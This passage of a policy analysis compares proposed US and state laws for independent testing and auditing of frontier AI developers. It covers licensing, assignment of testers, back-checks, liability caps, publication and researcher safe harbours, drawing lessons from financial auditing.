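| New York S10373 and A11636 | Introduced in May and July, not passed | A verifier the developer hires every year; only accredited ones from 2029 |
| California's ASSURE Act | Proposal | Independent auditors inside AI companies |
| Anthropic's framework | A company's policy proposal from June | At least one independent evaluator per developer |

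Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act in a release that Targeted News Service carried. He had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas for regulation in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026). Transformer's December article on the three main federal bills is the source for the MONITOR Act's approval duty and the SAFE AI Act's provisions. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) apparently describes the ASSURE Act.

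New York's Senate bill *S. 10373* (2026) and Assembly bill *A. 11636* (2026) have the same text and would restore the kind of audit duty that the legislature removed from the RAISE Act. Both will lapse at the end of the year unless the legislature passes them, and their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them in January.

### Licensing and discipline

Lawmakers can use licensing to screen out incompetent testers and discipline to deter lenient ones. Under the FRONTIER Act, an applicant for an IVO licence would submit a plan describing its tests, methods, staff and subcontractors. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could grant the licence only after finding the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. That is much stricter than requiring independence from one customer. METR, for example, might have to show that the free computing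 credit it gets from AI companies doesn't compromise its independence.

Under the bill, the Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out not to have acceptable protection against catastrophic risk. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This gives a tester that expects trouble a strong reason to put its doubts in writing, even if the customer dislikes them. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, the non-profit behind California's SB 813, praised the bill for promising a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes.

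This works only if someone can tell whether protection was acceptable. The bill defines acceptable protection as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Without a disaster to show which was right, two competent IVOs could disagree for years about whether a model meets that standard. Competition also has a mixed record, as the decline in the quality of credit ratings after Fitch's growth suggests.

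The threat of revoking an IVO's licence may be weak too, and the bill sets no fine as an alternative. If only three organisations hold licences, revoking one removes a third of the country's capacity. Prosecutors faced a similar problem after Andersen's collapse left only four large accounting firms. In 2005, they let KPMG settle a criminal case over tax shelters for $456 million instead of indicting it, and many observers thought they feared losing another firm. A regulator needs smaller sanctions that it would be willing to use, such as fines or a ban on taking new customers.

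Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites Andersen as proof that one fraud can destroy an auditor. The case also shows that this risk doesn't always keep an auditor honest.

### Assignment and pooled payment

A licensed tester can still be lenient to keep a developer as a customer. If a regulator chose the tester instead of the developer, testers would no longer win work by being lenient. The regulator could choose at random from licensed testers who have the right skills and no conflict of interest, and let the developer object once, with a stated reason.

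The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for this, although it tested assignment together with central payment, back-checks and bonuses. In May 2010, the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a similar system for credit ratings, in which a board would assign an agency to rate each new complex debt product. The final law instead told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the problem, and the SEC never adopted the system. The FRONTIER Act and the New York bills both let the developer choose its evaluator.

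The main objection to having a regulator choose the tester is that it may choose badly. An expert in biological weapons is a poor choice for a model whose main danger is hacking, and a random draw among only three testers offers little protection. The developer may sometimes make a better-informed choice, even if its motives are worse.

A pooled levy addresses a related problem, which is that the developer being tested controls the tester's budget. Suppose eight developers together pay $12 million a year into a testing fund, in proportion to their spending on training. A developer with 40% of the spending pays $4.8 million regardless of how long its tester works or what the tester finds, so it saves nothing by demanding a shorter test. But a developer that still chooses its own tester can pick a lenient one.

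Anthropic's June 2026 framework, which the California committee's analysis quotes at length, suggested paying evaluators with either government money or pooled funding, so that they needn't depend on any one developer. Anthropic would have to pay the levy itself, so its support suggests that the cost wouldn't be prohibitive. The PCAOB's levy shows that the United States can collect money this way, though it pays for supervision and not for the audits.

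English local government shows what can go wrong when a central body chooses auditors and sets their fees, as one does for most councils. An official review in 2020 concluded that the fees were too low. Auditors signed off only 5 of 467 sets of accounts for 2022–23 by the deadline, partly because the firms were short of staff. A developer that pays its own auditor can offer more money when nobody will take the job, whereas a public fund may have to wait for a new budget.

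### Back-checks

Repeating a sample of a tester's work, as the engineers did in Gujarat, can expose false or careless results even when the developer chooses the tester.

A regulator could repeat part of each evaluation, which is more practical than repeating a few evaluations in full when there are only eight a year. Suppose an evaluator reports 50 tests but invented the results of five. If a second team repeats ten tests chosen at random, the chance that it picks at least one of the invented ones is:

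1 − (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ÷ (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ≈ 69%

An evaluator that faces those odds every year would be foolish to invent results. But the second team might not catch an evaluator that chose easy tests, because it would get the same results when it repeated them. Somebody also has to judge whether the first team chose the right tests.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. Among the bills with a published text, this comes closest to a back-check. But the order is optional, and the bill doesn't require a different IVO to do the extra assessment. Having a different team repeat a fixed share of assessments, chosen at random, would be harder to avoid and would produce an error rate for each tester.

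Back-checks of AI need good records. The second team must have the same version of the model, the same instructions and tools, and a rule about how large a difference counts as an error. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that oversight under the FRONTIER Act begins too late without records made at the time. The bill does require developers and IVOs to keep each report and its supporting materials for five years, but it doesn't clearly require developers to keep the model itself.

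### Liability for negligent reports

Liability would make a tester pay for some of the harm that a careless report allows. The FRONTIER Act would instead protect a licensed IVO from nearly all claims over catastrophic harm from a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed the act and its regulations could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

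There is a practical reason to protect evaluators from very large damages awards, even though doing so looks generous. Suppose an evaluator charges $1 million for an assessment, and each assessment carries a 1 in 200 chance that a court will order the evaluator to pay $1 billion. The expected cost is $5 million, five times the fee. No sensible evaluator would accept the work, and a small one ordered to pay would go bankrupt long before it had compensated the victims.

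A cap on liability could preserve some of the incentive. At $10 million, the expected cost in the example falls to $50,000, which the evaluator could insure against and include in its fee. Germany caps the liability of listed companies' auditors at €16 million for ordinary negligence. If the cap didn't apply to gross negligence, the most careless evaluators would risk larger damages.

Some evidence suggests that liability improves audits. American auditors face stricter liability when a company first sells shares to the public than in later years. Venkataraman, Weber and Willenborg (2008), in *Litigation Risk, Audit Quality, and Audit Fees*, found that the accounts audited under the stricter rules were more cautious and that the audits cost more. A company's first share sale is unusual in other ways, so liability may not explain the whole difference.

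Several proposals focus on developers instead. The SAFE AI Act draft would make them liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care for AI companies in September. Either rule could give developers a reason to want careful testers without deterring testers.

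### Fuller publication

Laws can require companies to publish evaluation reports so that outsiders can check them. Researchers and the state comptroller found many of the flaws in New York's hiring audits only because employers had to post the results. A regulator could also help buyers choose a tester by publishing each tester's reports and error rate.

The pending bills would improve on Illinois's law in different ways. The New York bills would require the verifier, not the developer, to write and publish the summary. The verifier would also have to judge whether the developer's redactions were legal and whether the developer's public statements about catastrophic risk contradicted the findings. State officials could read the full report on request.

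Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate over a finished report before the government saw it. State attorneys general who opted in could challenge redactions in the public copy. If the IVO later learned that a finding was no longer valid, it would have seven days to send a correction.

Anthropic's framework would give evaluators the most freedom. They would publish their own review of a developer's risk report, including any disagreement about the level of risk, and could criticise the developer's conduct during the review. Sensitive details such as a model's design would stay confidential.

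A full report could teach attackers how to defeat a model's safeguards, which is a good reason to keep parts of it from the public but a weaker reason to keep them from the regulator.

### Protection for uninvited researchers

Testers invited by a company can see more, but they depend on the company for that access. Academics, journalists and hobbyists who test without a contract are more independent, but they risk losing their accounts or being sued if their tests break the company's terms of use. A legal "safe harbour" would protect them if they acted in good faith, avoided harming users and told the company about serious flaws before publishing them.

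Software security offers a precedent for protecting people who test AI systems. Many companies pay bounties for reports of flaws, and since 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main computer-crime law. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it doesn't clearly cover someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias or dangerous advice.

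Speakers at an October 2024 workshop called for stronger legal protection, according to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, explained that security testers have established rules about whom to tell about a flaw and when, while AI researchers improvise. If a flaw in one model affects every company that has built a product on that model, it isn't clear whom the researcher should warn. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a system for coordinating reports of such flaws.

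Companies worry, with some justification, that attackers will pose as researchers. Registering researchers in advance would help, as long as the company being tested couldn't block registration. A safe harbour would cost the government little and would reward testers for finding faults. But uninvited researchers can test only what the public can use, so they can't replace testers who can examine unreleased models.

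### Testing by government

The government could avoid the conflict of interest by testing models itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that, with only about five frontier laboratories, assessment by the government could be faster and more independent than assessment by a new private industry. It adds that such a rule is only as strong as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that would have to keep up with every release.

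Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with mandatory tests by a qualified third party and a power to block unsafe models. But the FAA lacks the staff to check every part of an aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification. Boeing's own staff did much of this work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congress tightened the rules for this delegation in 2020.

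The SAFE AI Act and California's proposal would place testers inside the companies permanently. The United States already stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, and limits how long each one stays at a plant to keep them from becoming too friendly with its staff. Resident testers could watch a model during training and notice when a company departs from its own policies, which yearly visitors may miss. Government testers would have no contract with the company to lose, but they might hope for a better-paid job there.

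### Should standards or mandates come first?

Business groups argue that lawmakers should establish an AI auditing profession before they require anyone to hire auditors. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations described the supply of AI auditors as "virtually non-existent". The groups wanted auditors to be certified, follow common standards, keep information confidential and face consequences for misconduct. BSA's David London told MLex that California should build on national and international standards instead of creating its own.

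These conditions are sensible, but some of the opposition evidently concerned more than the order of events. AB 1405 required nobody to buy an audit, and it was an attempt to create much of the framework the letter asked for. The Chamber also opposed SB 813 unless amended, arguing that a seven-person commission couldn't master every use of AI.

Meanwhile, four California bills lost their audit requirements in 2025, according to the committee's analysis. One was SB 53, whose audits would not have started until 2030, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Legislators dropped the requirement even though a grace period of more than four years would have given an auditing profession time to form.

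Supporters of early mandates reply that firms won't train testers or pay to develop standards unless they have customers. Anthropic took a middle position in 2024, arguing for a trial system to gather evidence about what works, but by June 2026 it wanted binding rules.

The history of financial auditing gives each side some support:

- **Britain** required company audits in 1844, before it had an organised profession. The auditors were often shareholders with no training. Parliament dropped the requirement in 1856 and restored it in 1900, after accountants had formed professional bodies. It didn't require auditors to be qualified until the late 1940s.
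- **The United States** had licensed accountants for decades before federal law required listed companies to have audits in the 1930s. Common auditing standards came later. In 1938, investigators found that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had invented about $19 million of assets. Its auditors hadn't counted the stock or contacted the supposed customers, because normal practice didn't require it. The profession made both checks standard in 1939 and adopted general auditing standards in 1948.

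Demanding high standards before there are enough testers can delay a law, as happened with medical devices in Europe. The EU made it harder to become a notified body, the type of organization that assesses devices, and only about 20 had qualified when the new rules took effect in May 2021. In 2023, the EU gave manufacturers several more years to comply because the assessors couldn't keep up. New York's hiring law had the opposite problem, since it required audits but set hardly any standard for a good one.

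Mandates therefore seem to create auditors, but the first audits are often poor, and standards tend to improve after somebody discovers the problems. When an audit concerns catastrophic risk, those problems could lead to severe harm before anyone finds them. The Chamber's argument is strongest for model evaluation, because requiring an evaluation doesn't help if nobody has invented a method for it. The argument is weaker for compliance audits, where an auditor mainly needs access, patience and a clear set of promises to check.

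The pending bills suggest ways to do both. Until 2029, the New York bills would let a developer hire any verifier that had no financial ties to it, while a state office wrote rules on accreditation and access. From then on, only accredited verifiers would qualify. The FRONTIER Act would start its compliance audits a year after enactment. Its IVO assessments would begin a year after the first IVO with spare capacity got a licence, so developers wouldn't need an assessment before a licensed IVO was available. But a slow or unwilling regulator could postpone the assessments indefinitely by licensing nobody. New York's fixed date seems safer, because delay would put pressure on the state office as well as on developers.

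### What the remedies would cost

Strict rules drive out small testers. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. On average, the firms that left had been worse than those that stayed, and their former clients got better audits from their new auditors. The loss was probably worthwhile in a market with hundreds of competitors. In AI testing, where a handful of organisations do most of the frontier work, losing even one good specialist could do more harm than removing several bad ones would do good.

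Fixed costs, such as a licence, secure premises and staff checks, make this worse for testers that do few assessments. The FRONTIER Act would help by letting an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, who would have to follow the same rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest.

Small developers are easier to protect. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that the FRONTIER Act spares them by linking its duties to heavy spending on AI. The bill's thresholds are also better targeted than Illinois's. A company that has spent $1 billion on AI and earned $60 million over three years would need an audit under the bill but not in Illinois, which doesn't count spending. A company with almost no sales would still not need an audit under either.

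Any licensing body risks capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. KPMG hired staff from the PCAOB, and people at the firm used leaked lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and over cheating in staff exams. An early version of SB 813 reserved two of the seven seats on its standards commission for AI businesses. The commission needs some industry knowledge, but a developer that helps write the test has an interest in making it one it can pass. The New York bills would let the state forbid a verifier's employees from joining a frontier developer for a period after they leave. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to report every year on the IVO market and on threats to its independence.

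Security conflicts with most of the other goals, because every back-check, regulator's copy and resident monitor gives a thief another target. A regulator could reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, but it would then face the same restrictions that make it hard for auditors to catch errors.

The shortage of experts may be the tightest limit on these remedies. Suppose 300 people can evaluate frontier models well. If a government laboratory hired 60 of them, a licensing office 20 and a back-check team 30, more than a third would have left the organisations that these new bodies were meant to supervise or replace. Legislators who adopted all eight remedies at once might get more supervision but fewer tests. For the first few years, it would make more sense to assign experts to back-checks and government testing, which produce evidence about models,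 than to elaborate licensing, which mostly produces evidence about testers.
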